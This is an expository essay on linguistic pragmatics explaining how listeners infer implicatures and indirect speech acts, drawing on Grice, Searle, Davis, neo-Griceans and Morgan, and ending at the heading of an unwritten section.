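# How listeners infer what speakers mean but do not say

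## What speakers mean without saying it

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies how people use language in particular situations. One of its main subjects is how speakers communicate things they don't say. In a standard example, Alan asks, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and Barb answers, "I have to work." In a typical exchange like this, Barb means that she is not going, and Alan understands this.

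Barb's reply, "I have to work," mentions neither Paul nor a party, and it would still be true if she went to Paul's straight after her shift. It has nothing in common with the answer, that she is not going, except that both are about Barb. Alan therefore cannot reach the answer by reading the sentence more carefully or by filling in a missing word. He has to infer it, mostly from evidence outside the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists his evidence as what Barb said, what he asked, his assumption that she was responding to his question, and some background knowledge, such as that going to Paul's party is not work. Even something as obvious as that last item matters, because if Barb were a bartender and Paul had hired her for the night, "I have to work" would mean that she was going.

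### Saying, implicating and meaning

The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study such cases systematically, and most of the vocabulary is his. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) used "say" in a narrow sense, close to the conventional meaning of the words. Anyone who knows English partly understands what a speaker says with "He is in the grip of a vice". To understand it fully, a listener must also use the situation to work out who "he" is, when the speaker uttered the sentence, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a clamp. The listener then knows *what is said*, the proposition that the sentence literally expresses in its context of use.

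An *implicature* is something a speaker means by saying something else, and the matching verb is "implicate". When Alan asks whether she is going to Paul's, Barb says that she has to work and implicates that she is not going. The difference between what she says and what she implicates affects how people judge her. If she knows that she has the evening off, she is lying. If she does have to work but plans to go to Paul's afterwards, she has misled Alan without telling him anything false.

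The boundary between saying and implicating is less clear than this example suggests. In *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, the philosopher Kent Bach discusses remarks such as "Jack and Jill are married". A speaker would normally mean that they are married to each other, but the sentence does not express that, since she could add "but not to each other" without contradicting herself. Yet she seems to mean one thing, a fuller version of what she said, rather than one thing said and another implicated. Bach calls this "impliciture", with an *i*, though other theorists draw the lines elsewhere. In such a case the listener starts from the sentence and adds a little to it. To get from "I have to work" to a remark about Paul's party, the listener also needs the question it answers.

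Philosophers of language also describe utterances as acts, such as stating, asking, promising, warning and apologising. In an *indirect speech act*, the speaker performs one such act by performing another. The usual example, from the philosopher John Searle, is "Can you pass the salt?", which has the form of a question about someone's abilities but serves as a request for salt. Implicating is indirect in the same way. By making a statement about her work, Barb answers a question about a party (and, if Alan was inviting her, turns him down).

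When Barb means that she is not going, she presumably does more than cause Alan to believe it. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, used a series of odd cases to try to identify what more is needed. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, and may well succeed, but nobody would say that he *meant* anything by the handkerchief. His plan depends on the detective not recognising his intention. Grice therefore added the condition that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise the intention.

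People can openly let someone know something without telling them, so a definition of meaning has to separate the two. A child who feels faint lets her mother see how pale she is, hoping for help. A man leaves the china that his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to find. Grice explained the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If a man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X, Mr. X draws the same conclusion he would have drawn if he had come across it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, Mr. X's conclusion depends on whether he thinks the man is passing on information or just doodling. The man means something by what he shows only when he shows the drawing. *Speaker meaning*, then, is what a speaker intends an audience to take from an utterance, partly through recognising that intention.

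Bach argues that a listener starts from the general presumption that anyone who speaks to somebody intends to communicate something, and then looks for what it could be. Alan therefore doesn't need to know Barb's particular intention before he can discover it, so the inference is not circular. Bach also separates understanding from believing. Barb has communicated successfully once Alan sees that she means she is not going, even if he still expects her to show up.

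### Communicating something and giving it away

Alan may learn more from the reply than Barb means him to. Perhaps her voice wavers and he notices that she is nervous, or she answers a little too fast and he suspects that she is avoiding Paul. The nervousness and the motive are as unstated as the "no", but Barb communicated only the "no", and Alan detected the rest himself.

Whether a speaker means something depends on what role the listener's recognition of her intention plays. Bach imagines someone who yawns while saying "I am sleepy". Her listener will think that she is sleepy, but the yawn would have led him to think so whatever she had said, so recognising her intention adds nothing. In other cases, recognition ruins the effect. A man who runs himself down to seem modest will fail as soon as his listener recognises that aim. His motive is unstated in a much stronger sense than Barb's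 refusal, because he needs the listener to miss it.

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, a survey of their own account of communication, describe the difference as two layers of intention. The *informative intention* is to inform an audience of something. The *communicative intention* is to inform the audience of that informative intention. In their example, a guest who quietly leaves her empty glass where her host will see it, hoping he will conclude that she might like another drink, has only an informative intention. If she waves the glass at him or says "My glass is empty", she has both. Silence can also work either way. Someone who doesn't answer a question may simply reveal that he cannot or will not answer, or he may keep silent so that the questioner sees he is refusing.

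Sperber and Wilson (2015) argue in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* that the line between showing and meaning is less sharp than Grice wanted. They describe a continuum along which the audience relies more or less on the communicator's intention. In another of Grice's examples, a man responds to an invitation to play squash by displaying his bandaged leg. The bandage is weak evidence that he cannot play, since it might be fake or cover a scratch, but displaying it in reply to the invitation strengthens the case. A plaster cast would nearly settle the matter by itself. Barb's reply probably belongs somewhere on the continuum too. If Alan had merely overheard her agreeing to an evening shift, he would already have had some reason not to expect her. Her offering the fact as an answer gives him the rest of the evidence that she is refusing. There is still a contrast between a refusal that she wants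 Alan to recognise and a nervousness that she would rather he missed.

Communicating and detecting both draw on *theory of mind*, also called mentalising, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, defined it as imputing mental states to oneself and others. People also use it well outside conversation. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching expectantly through her purse and gathers that she wants something and thinks it is in there, though she is not addressing anyone. On Grice's analysis, a listener has a harder job than the onlooker because he must recognise an intention about his own thoughts. Whether listeners really reason this way or have some quicker route is a question for experiments.

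### Three kinds of implicature

Implicatures differ in how much the words help the listener. In a *conventional* implicature, the meaning of the words determines what is implied. Grice's example is "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." The speaker says that the man is English and that he is brave. By using "therefore", she also commits herself to the idea that his bravery follows from his being English, though Grice did not want to call her remark strictly false if it does not follow. She cannot assert the sentence and then disown the connection. "But" and "even" work the same way.

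All other implicatures in this scheme are *conversational*, meaning they depend on the context. The speaker can also *cancel* them, which means withdrawing or blocking them without contradicting what she said. If Barb had added "But I might be able to leave early", she would not have implicated that she was missing the party.

Some conversational implicatures go with a particular form of words in a wide range of contexts, and Grice called these *generalised*. For example, "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all of them do. Bach quotes John Stuart Mill, who made a similar observation in 1867. Mill remarked that a person who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, not because the words mean that, but because the speaker would most likely have mentioned it if she had. He added that the inference presupposes that the speaker knew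 whether the children she saw were all of them. A speaker can easily cancel the implicature by saying "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do." The context can also change what is implicated. When Fred asks Gina whether she *knows* if all athletes smoke, and she replies that some do, she implicates that she does not know about the rest.

Barb's refusal is a *particularised* implicature, one that arises from the special features of a single occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barb implicates that she is not going, but the sentence "I have to work" does not itself implicate this. If Alan had asked "What are you going to do today?", she could have used the same words to implicate that she was going to work.

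This is the hard case for any account of understanding, because no word in the sentence triggers the implicature. A listener who has learned "therefore" has learned what it implicates. With "some", the listener knows the speaker passed over an obvious stronger word, "all", which greatly narrows the possible meanings. "I have to work" has no such clue. As a reply to "Another drink?" it declines the drink, and as a reply to "Why are you up so early?" it gives the reason. Said to someone who asks whether the lottery ticket came good, it is a rueful no. Nobody could list these messages under "work" in a dictionary, because there are as many of them as there are questions to answer.

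Sometimes a remark could imply more than one thing, even in context. In the example Grice used to introduce the term "implicature", a man asks how a mutual friend is doing in his job at a bank and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker might mean that the friend is likely to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepted that the list of possible explanations may be open-ended.

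Giving the explanation for an answer instead of the answer itself is a common form of implicature that people everywhere learn early in life. Alan has doubtless heard many people decline things by citing an obligation. Because he knows the pattern, he can treat the reply as an explanation, but he still has to work out what it explains.

### What the listener has to go on

According to Grice, a hearer relies on the conventional meaning of the words and their references, the context, other background knowledge, and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating and following certain maxims of conversation. For a case like Barb's, it helps to divide the evidence a little differently, into the words, the preceding question, knowledge of the world, knowledge of the speaker, and the voice. Most theories and experiments on the subject address how much each of these contributes. This is hard to judge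 by introspection because all the evidence reaches the listener at once and the conclusion usually feels immediate.

Alan learns from Barb's words that she has an obligation. The question sets the topic and calls for a yes or no. He also uses his knowledge of the world, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once and that jobs tend to take priority over parties. He may know more specific things about Barb, for example that she works nights, or that the last three times she said this she came anyway.

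Grice mentioned that a suitable tone can make it clear that a speaker lacks adequate grounds for what she is saying and must be getting at something else. Sperber and Wilson give the example of a passenger who asks when the next train to Oxford leaves, and a railway official who replies "12.48". In a neutral tone, he means only that the train leaves at 12.48. In an urgent tone, he asserts the same thing but may also be implicating that the train is about to go, or that the platform is a long way off. His tone is part of what he communicates, unlike Barb's wavering voice, which only gives her away.

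The last item on Grice's list is that all this evidence must be available to both parties, and both must know or assume that it is. This condition involves *common ground*, which is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she instead sends one email to both of them, the information becomes common ground.

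Some theorists require the mutual awareness to go on without end, so that both people believe a thing, both believe that both believe it, and so on. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, notes that four levels of this come to 30 propositions for two people and 120 for three, which nobody plausibly keeps in mind. A more manageable idea, which he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, is that people rely on a shared basis, such as an agreement they made aloud, that shows each of them that both have the information. Clark also separates *communal* common ground, which people share as members of a culture or profession, from *personal* common ground, which they build up through experiences together. This division roughly matches the one between Alan's knowledge of the world and his knowledge of Barb.

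Private knowledge still affects what a listener concludes. Suppose a colleague has told Alan that Barb's shift ends at six, and Barb does not know that he knows. He will understand her reply as a refusal, as she intends, because the question, the words and the usual facts about jobs and parties are common ground between them. He will also conclude that she does not want to come, which she did not mean to tell him.

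## Grice's account of how an implicature is worked out

Grice begins his explanation in *Logic and Conversation* by observing that talk does not normally consist of disconnected remarks, and would not be rational if it did. The people talking usually share a purpose, or at least a direction. It may be as definite as planning a holiday or as loose as a casual chat, but at every stage some remarks would be out of place. He therefore proposes that people expect each other to follow a rough general rule, the *Cooperative Principle*, which is to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation calls for at that point.

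Under this principle he placed more specific rules, the *maxims*, in four categories whose names he took from Kant.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more than that.
- Quality: try to tell the truth. Avoid saying anything you think is false or lack good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, keep it brief, and put things in order.

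Grice was tentative about the list. He suspected that the maxim against giving too much information was redundant, because relevance would cover it. He also wondered whether truthfulness belonged with the other maxims, since they seem to apply only once a speaker is being truthful. He admitted that "Be relevant" hid problems he found "exceedingly difficult", such as what kinds of relevance there are and how people can legitimately change the subject. This is a serious gap, because Barb's reply to Alan depends on relevance more than on any other maxim.

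Grice worded the maxims as instructions to speakers, but in his theory they mainly describe what hearers can expect. People have similar expectations when they do things together without talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book. Grice hoped to show that following the maxims is reasonable and not just a habit, because anyone who wants to inform or influence people has an interest in conversations that run this way. He was not sure he could prove this.

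Grice uses "cooperation" as a technical term, and Davies (2000) argues that readers tend to confuse it with the everyday notion. Barb is hardly being cooperative in the everyday sense when she turns Alan down, but she is cooperating fully in Grice's sense because she is answering his question.

### The inference, line by line

Grice set out a general pattern for working out an implicature. For Alan, it goes like this:

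1. Barb has said that she has to work. (Her sentence gives no time, so Alan must already assume that she means the evening of the party.)
2. There is no reason to think that she is ignoring the maxims, or at least the Cooperative Principle. She heard the question, and nothing suggests that she is refusing to answer it.
3. She could not be cooperating unless she thought that she was not going to the party.
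4. She knows that Alan can see this, and knows that he knows that she knows.
5. She has done nothing to stop him from thinking that she is not going.
6. She therefore intends him to think so, or is at least willing to let him.
7. So she has implicated that she is not going.

Step 3 relies on most of the world knowledge. It holds only if the usual facts about jobs and parties apply and Barb's shift overlaps with this party, so it fails if Paul has hired her to tend bar at it. Step 4 uses the same facts as things that Barb expects Alan to know. Cancellation would occur at step 5, for instance if Barb had added that she might be able to leave early.

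The pattern has no step for finding the message. Step 3 checks a candidate that the hearer already has in mind. Alan asked a yes-or-no question, so he has two main candidates to try. If the remark didn't answer a question, he would have to get a candidate from somewhere else.

Step 3 is also too strong if "could not" means that every other explanation is impossible. In *Conversational Implicature*, the linguist and philosopher Nicholas Allott (2018) describes a broad consensus that hearers don't deduce implicatures the way one proves a theorem. He explains that they use inference to the best explanation to work out why the speaker chose those words in those circumstances. Alan's conclusion is the best explanation of Barb's remark, but it could still be wrong.

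Grice also did not claim that hearers go through these steps in their heads. He allowed that they may grasp an implicature intuitively, so long as an argument could replace the intuition. Blome-Tillmann's *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* therefore treats the pattern as a rational reconstruction, which shows that the conclusion is justified, though hearers may reach it by a quite different mental process. On this reading, it is no objection to Grice that Alan understands Barb at once, but the pattern alone tells us little about how Alan does it.

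### Breaking a maxim openly

A speaker can fail to follow a maxim in several ways. She may break it quietly, in which case she is likely to mislead. She may opt out, for example by saying that her lips are sealed. She may face a clash, where she can follow one maxim only by breaking another. Or she may *flout* a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice and wonder why.

Grice's best-known example of flouting is a reference letter. A teacher writes on behalf of a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and the letter says only that Mr. X's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can see that this is far too little information. The teacher has not opted out of cooperating, or he would not have written at all. He does not lack the information, because Mr. X is his pupil, and he knows the reader wants to hear about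 philosophy. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down. This makes sense only if he thinks Mr. X is no good at philosophy, which is therefore what he implicates.

This inference, too, uses knowledge that isn't in the letter. The reader knows what references are for, that teachers can judge their own pupils, and that people dislike writing down harsh opinions. Without such facts, the reader couldn't tell the teacher's reason for saying too little from other possible reasons. Suppose two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend of theirs lives, hoping to visit him. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." She too has said less than the exchange requires, but here the likely explanation is a clash, since she could be more precise only by guessing. She therefore implicates that she doesn't know the town, whereas the teacher's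 brevity implies that he knows more than he is writing.

Speakers can flout the other maxims too. A man whose friend X has just betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend". Everyone present knows he does not believe this, so they look for a related claim he might believe and settle on the opposite. In another example, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs. X an old bag, and after an appalled silence another guest remarks on the delightful summer weather. By refusing to say anything relevant, the second guest implicates that the first has committed a gaffe.

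Grice thought real breaches of relevance like this were rare, and Barb's reply is probably not one. He discussed a very similar exchange, in which a motorist who has run out of petrol is told there is a garage round the corner. The speaker implicates that the garage is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol, but the connection is so obvious that Grice saw no clear violation of any maxim. Allott treats his own version, in which a woman answers an offer of chocolate cake with "I'm on a diet", as an apparent violation that disappears once the hearer supplies the implicature. The difference is small, since on both accounts the hearer adds whatever makes the remark relevant.

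### Tests for an implicature

Philosophers and linguists often need to know whether a speaker implicated something or whether her words mean it. As tests, they use three features that Grice attributed to conversational implicatures.

An implicature should be *calculable*, meaning that a hearer can work it out from what the speaker said, the maxims and the context. Barb's refusal passes this test. The contrast in "Jones is a philosopher, but she is down-to-earth" fails, because if "but" meant only "and", nothing would lead a hearer to suspect that the speaker saw a contrast. The example comes from Dinges's *The calculability test for conversational implicatures*, which also lists difficulties with the test. One is that people can implicate things by staying silent, whereas the first step of Grice's pattern requires that something be said. The test may also be too easy to pass, since Bottyán's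 *The operationality of Grice's tests for implicature* cites the linguist Jerrold Sadock's complaint that the maxims are so vague that a hearer can work out almost anything from them. Dinges's solution is to ask only whether hearers could still know what the speaker implicated if her words did not encode it. This makes the test more reliable, but it no longer covers how they would know.

The second test is *cancellation*, which can be explicit or contextual. A person asked whether she is going to a party can say "I don't like parties; but I'll go to this one anyway", explicitly cancelling the implied refusal without contradicting herself. "John is a bachelor, but he is married", by contrast, is a contradiction. Contextual cancellation requires only a situation in which the same words would not carry the implicature, as when Alan asks Barb what she is doing today.

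The best-known exception to explicit cancellation is a case by the philosopher Matthew Weiner. Alice is sprawled across two seats on a crowded train. Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room, then adds that she is just curious and doesn't mean that Alice should. This looks like a cancellation, but it only makes the demand ruder. In response, Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, weakened the test so that a speaker must be able to cancel the implicature in *some* context, not necessarily the original one. He imagined Sarah on a spaceship, testing a beam that may pin Alice to the seats. There she can say the same sentence, apologise for the misunderstanding, and explain that she really was just curious. Colonna Dahlman (2013), in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable*,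 argues more simply that Sarah fails to cancel on the train because she doesn't intend to.

Other exceptions involve implicatures that follow logically from what the speaker said. If someone asks whether anybody has ever put the shot more than 24 metres and a speaker replies that Hannah has, she conveys that somebody has, and cannot take that back without contradicting herself. Zakkou (2025), in *Entailed conversational implicatures*, argues that such cases are better not classed as implicatures, which would leave the test intact. Passing the test still doesn't prove that there is an implicature, because ambiguous sentences pass too. "Everyone speaks only one language" can mean that they all speak the same one. A speaker can rule that out without contradiction, but perhaps only because the sentence has two meanings.

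The last test is *non-detachability*. If an implicature comes from what a speaker says and not from her choice of words, it should survive a paraphrase. A speaker can turn down an invitation with "I'm not into parties" just as she can with "I don't like parties." The exceptions are implicatures that depend on the wording. A reviewer who writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of "Home Sweet Home" implicates that she sang terribly. If he had written that she sang it, he would have said much the same thing without the insult. Some things that are not implicatures also survive a paraphrase. Someone who says "He has left off beating his wife" takes it for granted that he used to beat her, and so does someone who says "He doesn't beat his wife any more."

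Barb's refusal passes all three tests, which confirms that it is an implicature. The tests do not explain how Alan recognizes the refusal, which is the subject of the main objections to Grice.

### Two objections

The first objection is that Grice's reasoning predicts implicatures that don't exist. Wayne Davis, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, illustrates this with the case that seems to suit Grice best, the step from "some" to "not all". Suppose a speaker says that some athletes smoke. "All athletes smoke" would have been more informative, and if she had believed it, she would have broken the maxim of quantity by not saying it. She is cooperating and has done nothing to block the conclusion, so by Grice's reasoning she implicates that not all athletes smoke.

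"Several athletes smoke", like "All athletes smoke", is more informative than "Some athletes smoke", so by the same steps a speaker who says the last implicates that it is not the case that several athletes smoke. Speakers rarely if ever mean that. Nor do they deny that 13% of athletes smoke, or that some smoke regularly, though both claims are stronger than the one they made. "I know that some athletes smoke" is stronger too, so by the same reasoning the speaker denies that she knows what she has just asserted. Davis concludes that the premises cannot be what produces the "not all" implicature, since they hold equally well where there is no such implicature. The derivation looks convincing because we already know that "some" implicates "not all".

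The same maxim can even lead to different kinds of conclusion. In the French example, Grice used it to conclude that the speaker doesn't know anything more precise. By that reasoning, someone who says "some" should implicate that she doesn't know whether "all" is true. Conversely, by the reasoning usually applied to "some", the traveller would implicate that the friend does not live in the southernmost part of France.

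A defender of Grice can point out that under the maxim speakers need to give only the information that the exchange requires, and few conversations require a percentage. This reply works better for "13%" than for "several". It also helps with Barb. Alan asked about one party, so her answer does not imply that she is going nowhere all evening, although that would be a more informative claim. But the same kind of reasoning can still go wrong. If Barb had been sorry to miss the party, saying so would have told Alan more, yet she need not be implying that she isn't sorry.

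The second objection is that a broken maxim may show that the speaker means something else without showing what. Davis's example is Don, a truck driver stuck in a blizzard, who tells his dispatcher that the weather is lovely. If she knows about the blizzard, she knows he can't mean it. On Grice's account, she then looks for an obviously related claim and arrives at the opposite. But metaphor also flouts the maxim of quality, so Don could instead be saying that he and his partner are getting along nicely in the cab, which would be a perfectly good contribution. The problem is worse with a remark such as "Iraq was Bush's Vietnam", which might mean that America lost, that its reasons for going in were misguided, or something else.

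The difficulty goes back to step 3 of the pattern, that the speaker *could not* be cooperating unless she thought a certain thing. Davis holds that a speaker hardly ever has to think any particular thing in order to cooperate. Barb could be cooperating if she meant that she would be late, or that she couldn't say yet. One suggested repair is to replace "must" with "is likely to", which fits the view of the inference as a search for the best explanation. Davis objects that someone can implicate a thing even when the evidence does not favour it. This is a good objection to a definition of implicature, since the speaker's intention settles what she means, but a weaker one to an account of how listeners understand, because a listener has only the evidence and will sometimes get it wrong. If the repair is accepted, though, something other than the maxims must make one explanation more likely than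 another.

Blome-Tillmann answers both objections by claiming less for the theory. If the maxims only provide a criterion for recognising implicatures, and do not predict them, it hardly matters that they also allow other implicatures or sometimes conflict. Davis replies that a criterion is not much use if it accepts implicatures that don't exist and misses ones that do. Even a useful criterion would not explain how Alan reasons from the job to the party.

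### Revised principles

*Neo-Griceans*, linguists who mostly follow Grice, have tried to repair his theory by replacing the maxims with fewer and sharper principles. (Sperber and Wilson went further and replaced them all with a single principle of relevance.) Laurence Horn proposed two. The Q-principle is that speakers should say as much as they can, and the R-principle is that they should say no more than they must, with each principle limiting the other. Under Q, the hearer assumes that what the speaker left out is not so, and "He entered a house" therefore suggests that the house was not his own. Under R, the hearer fills in what the speaker left out because it was too ordinary to mention, and "He broke a finger" therefore suggests that the finger was his own.

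Stephen Levinson uses similar principles and adds a third, the M-principle, for unusual wording. "She stopped the machine" suggests that she did it in the normal way, whereas "She got the machine to stop" suggests that she did it some other way, perhaps by kicking it.

These principles describe two real patterns, but the critics ask why each sentence follows the pattern it does. Applying Q to the finger sentence would wrongly imply that the man broke somebody else's finger, and applying R to the house sentence would wrongly imply that the house was his. Levinson tried to settle such conflicts by ranking Q above M and M above R. Yan Huang, another neo-Gricean, generally gives R priority unless the speaker has used a contrasting expression. Davis objects that Levinson's ranking makes the finger sentence hard to explain and Huang's makes the house sentence hard to explain.

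Horn's work on scales does more to limit overgeneration. A *Horn scale* is a set of words ordered by strength, such as "all, most, many, some", and a speaker who uses a weaker word implicates that the stronger ones don't apply. If the items on a scale must be common single words, then "13%" and "over 90%" are excluded. But "several" is a common single word, and "some" doesn't implicate "not several" the way it implicates "not all". Davis suspects that there may be no systematic reason for this, any more than there is for "good, better, best".

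Neo-Gricean work does little to explain Barb's implied refusal. Allott notes that the neo-Griceans have concentrated on inferences that depend on a particular word or construction, and treat generalised implicatures as a separate kind. Barb's refusal is a particularised implicature, and no single word or odd phrasing triggers it. The R-principle could explain why she left the refusal unsaid, since she had no need to say more, but it doesn't explain how Alan works out that she is refusing.

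### Convention

Davis argues instead that much of what Grice attributed to reasoning from principles is really custom. English speakers use "some" to convey "not all" because that is an established practice, which children learn along with the vocabulary. The implicature is not part of the meaning of "some", since a speaker can cancel it, but no one has to derive it from the maxims each time. On this view, the "several" implicature is missing because no such custom exists. This explains rather little, however, because one can say the same of any missing implicature, and Davis leaves the origin of each custom to historical linguistics.

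His account explains implicatures that belong to a single occasion by combining custom with intention. What Barb means depends on what she intends, and Alan can discover her intention the same way people explain any behaviour. One piece of evidence is people's habit of declining things by citing an obligation. The Cooperative Principle still describes how speakers usually behave, and Alan can use it like any other known tendency.

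The philosopher Ernie Lepore and the computer scientist Matthew Stone give convention an even larger role. In *Imagination and Convention*, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they maintain that the category of conversational implicatures "does no theoretical work". They think linguistic rules that Griceans have overlooked account for much of what is called implicature. Lepore and Stone (2016), in *Précis of Imagination and Convention*, also emphasize discourse coherence, the ways in which one utterance connects to the next, for example by explaining or answering it. They think that a speaker who uses a metaphor often invites the hearer to explore a comparison and has no single hidden message for the hearer to find.

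Custom and coherence both lead Alan to hear Barb's reply as an explanation rather than a change of subject. But it would also be an explanation if she were the bartender, so Alan has to know where she works to tell whether she means yes or no.

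## Indirect requests: inference or convention

Searle (1975), in *Indirect Speech Acts*, analysed a refusal almost identical to Barb's. One student says, "Let's go to the movies tonight", and another replies, "I have to study for an exam." The second student means what she says, and she also means no. Searle called the refusal her *primary* act, because it is what she mainly wants to do, and the statement about the exam her *secondary* act, because it is only her means of refusing. Souza (2023), in *The Philosophy Behind the Conversation*, describes the puzzle as a mismatch between the two acts. The proposal calls for a reply that commits her to going or not going, but she describes her obligations instead.

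Searle reconstructed in ten steps how the student who made the proposal could get from one act to the other:

1. He has made a proposal, and she has replied that she has to study for an exam.
2. She is presumably cooperating, so she intends her reply to be relevant.
3. A relevant reply would accept the proposal, reject it, make a counterproposal or discuss it further.
4. Taken literally, her reply does none of these things.
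5. So she probably means more than she says.
6. Studying for an exam usually takes up much of an evening, and so does going to the movies.
7. So she probably can't do both tonight.
8. To accept a proposal properly, a person must be able to carry it out.
9. So what she has said implies that she probably can't accept.
10. So she is probably rejecting the proposal.

Grice's pattern tests a message that the hearer already has in mind, while Searle's also helps the hearer find one. Step 3 gives the hearer a short list of candidates, because there are only a few kinds of reply to a proposal. Step 8 then connects one of them to what the speaker said. Grice had relied on the instruction to be relevant for all of this.

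Step 6 of the derivation still depends on ordinary knowledge about exams and films. Searle pointed out that "I have to eat popcorn tonight" and "I have to tie my shoes" would not normally count as refusals, although they have the same form as the reply about the exam. He was also right to write "probably" so often, because the student could cancel the refusal by adding that the two of them should see the film anyway.

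### What a request requires

Requests have an especially wide range of indirect forms. In *Toward a Computational Theory of Indirect Speech Acts*, a study of how a computer might recognise indirect requests, Brown (1979) lists seventeen ways to ask someone to write a program. Only the first two, "I request that you write a program" and "Write a program", are direct. The others include asking whether the person could write it, saying that one wants it written, and saying that one would like a program.

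Searle explained this variety by the *felicity conditions* of a request, which are the requirements that an utterance must meet to be a proper request. The course notes *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025) apply his four conditions to passing the salt:

- Preparatory condition: the hearer is able to pass the salt.
- Sincerity condition: the speaker wants him to pass it.
- Propositional content condition: the speaker is talking about something that the hearer will do in the future.
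- Essential condition: the utterance counts as an attempt to get him to do it.

Searle noticed that speakers can make a request by stating that one of the first three conditions holds, or by asking whether it does. "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the hearer's ability, "I want you to pass the salt" states the speaker's wish, and "Will you pass the salt?" asks about the future act. A speaker can't sensibly ask about her own wish, so the pattern correctly predicts that nobody requests salt by saying "Do I want you to pass the salt?"

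The hearer can therefore reason about "Can you pass the salt?" much as the student reasons about the exam. He assumes that the speaker has some purpose in asking. Both can see that he is able to pass the salt, so she is unlikely to want that information. But his ability matters if she wants him to pass it, and people at dinner often want salt, so she is probably making a request. If a physiotherapist asks a patient with an injured shoulder the same question, the patient can take it literally, because the physiotherapist may really want to know.

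This explains why, in Searle's example, a speaker can't ask for salt by remarking that it is mined in the Tatra mountains, but not why "Are you capable of passing the salt?" sounds like a real question or an insult. That sentence raises the same condition as "Can you pass the salt?", so the condition alone can't account for the difference. Searle accepted that custom plays a part, and held that "Can you...?" has become an established way of making requests without losing its literal meaning.

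### Customary forms and hints

Jerrold Sadock went further and argued that "Can you close the window?" is linguistically ambiguous, with one meaning that asks about ability and another that asks for action. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* reviews his evidence, much of which comes from the word "please". "Can you close the window?" may be a question about the hearer's strength, but "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request. Other phrases work similarly. In "Since I have my arms full, could you close the door?", the speaker's full arms explain the request but would not explain a question about the hearer's abilities.

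Ruytenbeek doubts that the ambiguity account can extend much beyond "can" and "will" to the many other ways of making a request. Another difficulty is that a hearer can respond to both meanings at once, by saying "Yes, of course" and handing over the salt. People don't normally respond to both meanings of a truly ambiguous word. Someone who hears that a friend is at the bank settles on either the river or the building.

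A *hint* is an indirect request whose wording is not customarily used to make requests. The usual example is "It's cold in here", said to someone sitting beside an open window. Ruytenbeek treats the request as a conversational implicature. "Please" doesn't fit naturally in the middle of the sentence. The hearer must supply unstated facts, such as that the window is letting in the cold, that the speaker minds, and that the hearer could shut it. The same remark could be a request for a blanket, a suggestion to move to another room, or only a complaint.

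The most useful difference between hints and "Can you...?" requests is how much of the message the words supply. "Can you close the window?" names the action and who should do it, so the hearer only has to recognise that it is a request, not a question. With "It's cold in here", the hearer also has to work out the action. Hints are therefore much more like Barb's reply, whose words also leave out the message, than "Can you...?" requests are.

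Some indirect requests fall between convention and inference. Brown separates requests that state the desired action from those that leave it implicit, and discusses "Can you reach the salt?" and "Must you smoke?" alongside "It's cold in here". "Can you reach the salt?" mentions only reaching, but the speaker wants the hearer to pass the salt. "Must you smoke?" names an action the speaker doesn't want the hearer to do. Brown concludes that indirect speech acts are too varied for a single method of processing, and that a computer would need different methods for fixed forms, for requests that state the action and for those that don't.

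### How an inference turns into a habit

The linguist Jerry Morgan included both inference and convention in his account of indirect requests. His *Two Types of Convention in Indirect Speech Acts* (1978) distinguishes conventions *of* a language, which give words such as "salt" their meanings, from conventions *about* its use, which concern what people customarily say for a given purpose, such as asking for salt with "Can you...?" The question keeps its literal meaning, and hearers know from custom that speakers normally use it to make a request.

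Morgan called the result a *short-circuited implicature*. The first people to make requests this way presumably relied on their hearers to reason as Searle describes. Once the practice became common, hearers could go straight from the wording to the request. The implicature is still calculable in Grice's sense, since anyone unfamiliar with the custom could work it out, but people who know the custom no longer need to.

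A habit of this kind can eventually erase the literal meaning. Morgan's example is "goodbye", which began as "God be with you" and is now a parting word even between atheists. "Can you pass the salt?" still has its literal meaning, so a hearer with an injured arm can answer it literally.

The idea also explains why two sentences that raise the same felicity condition may differ in force. "Are you capable of passing the salt?" would support the same inference as "Can you pass the salt?", but English speakers don't habitually use it to make requests. The idea explains less about hints. A person may learn that remarks about the temperature are often requests, but that won't tell him whether a particular remark is about the window or the heating. The inference from Barb's reply is hard to shorten for the same reason. People customarily cite work to decline things, but relying on that custom would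 mislead Alan if Barb were the bartender.

Understanding usually feels immediate whichever of these routes a hearer takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists disagree about whether recognising an implicature requires a special kind of inference. Psychologists have therefore tried to measure how long understanding takes and what the literal meaning contributes.

### Whether the literal meaning comes first

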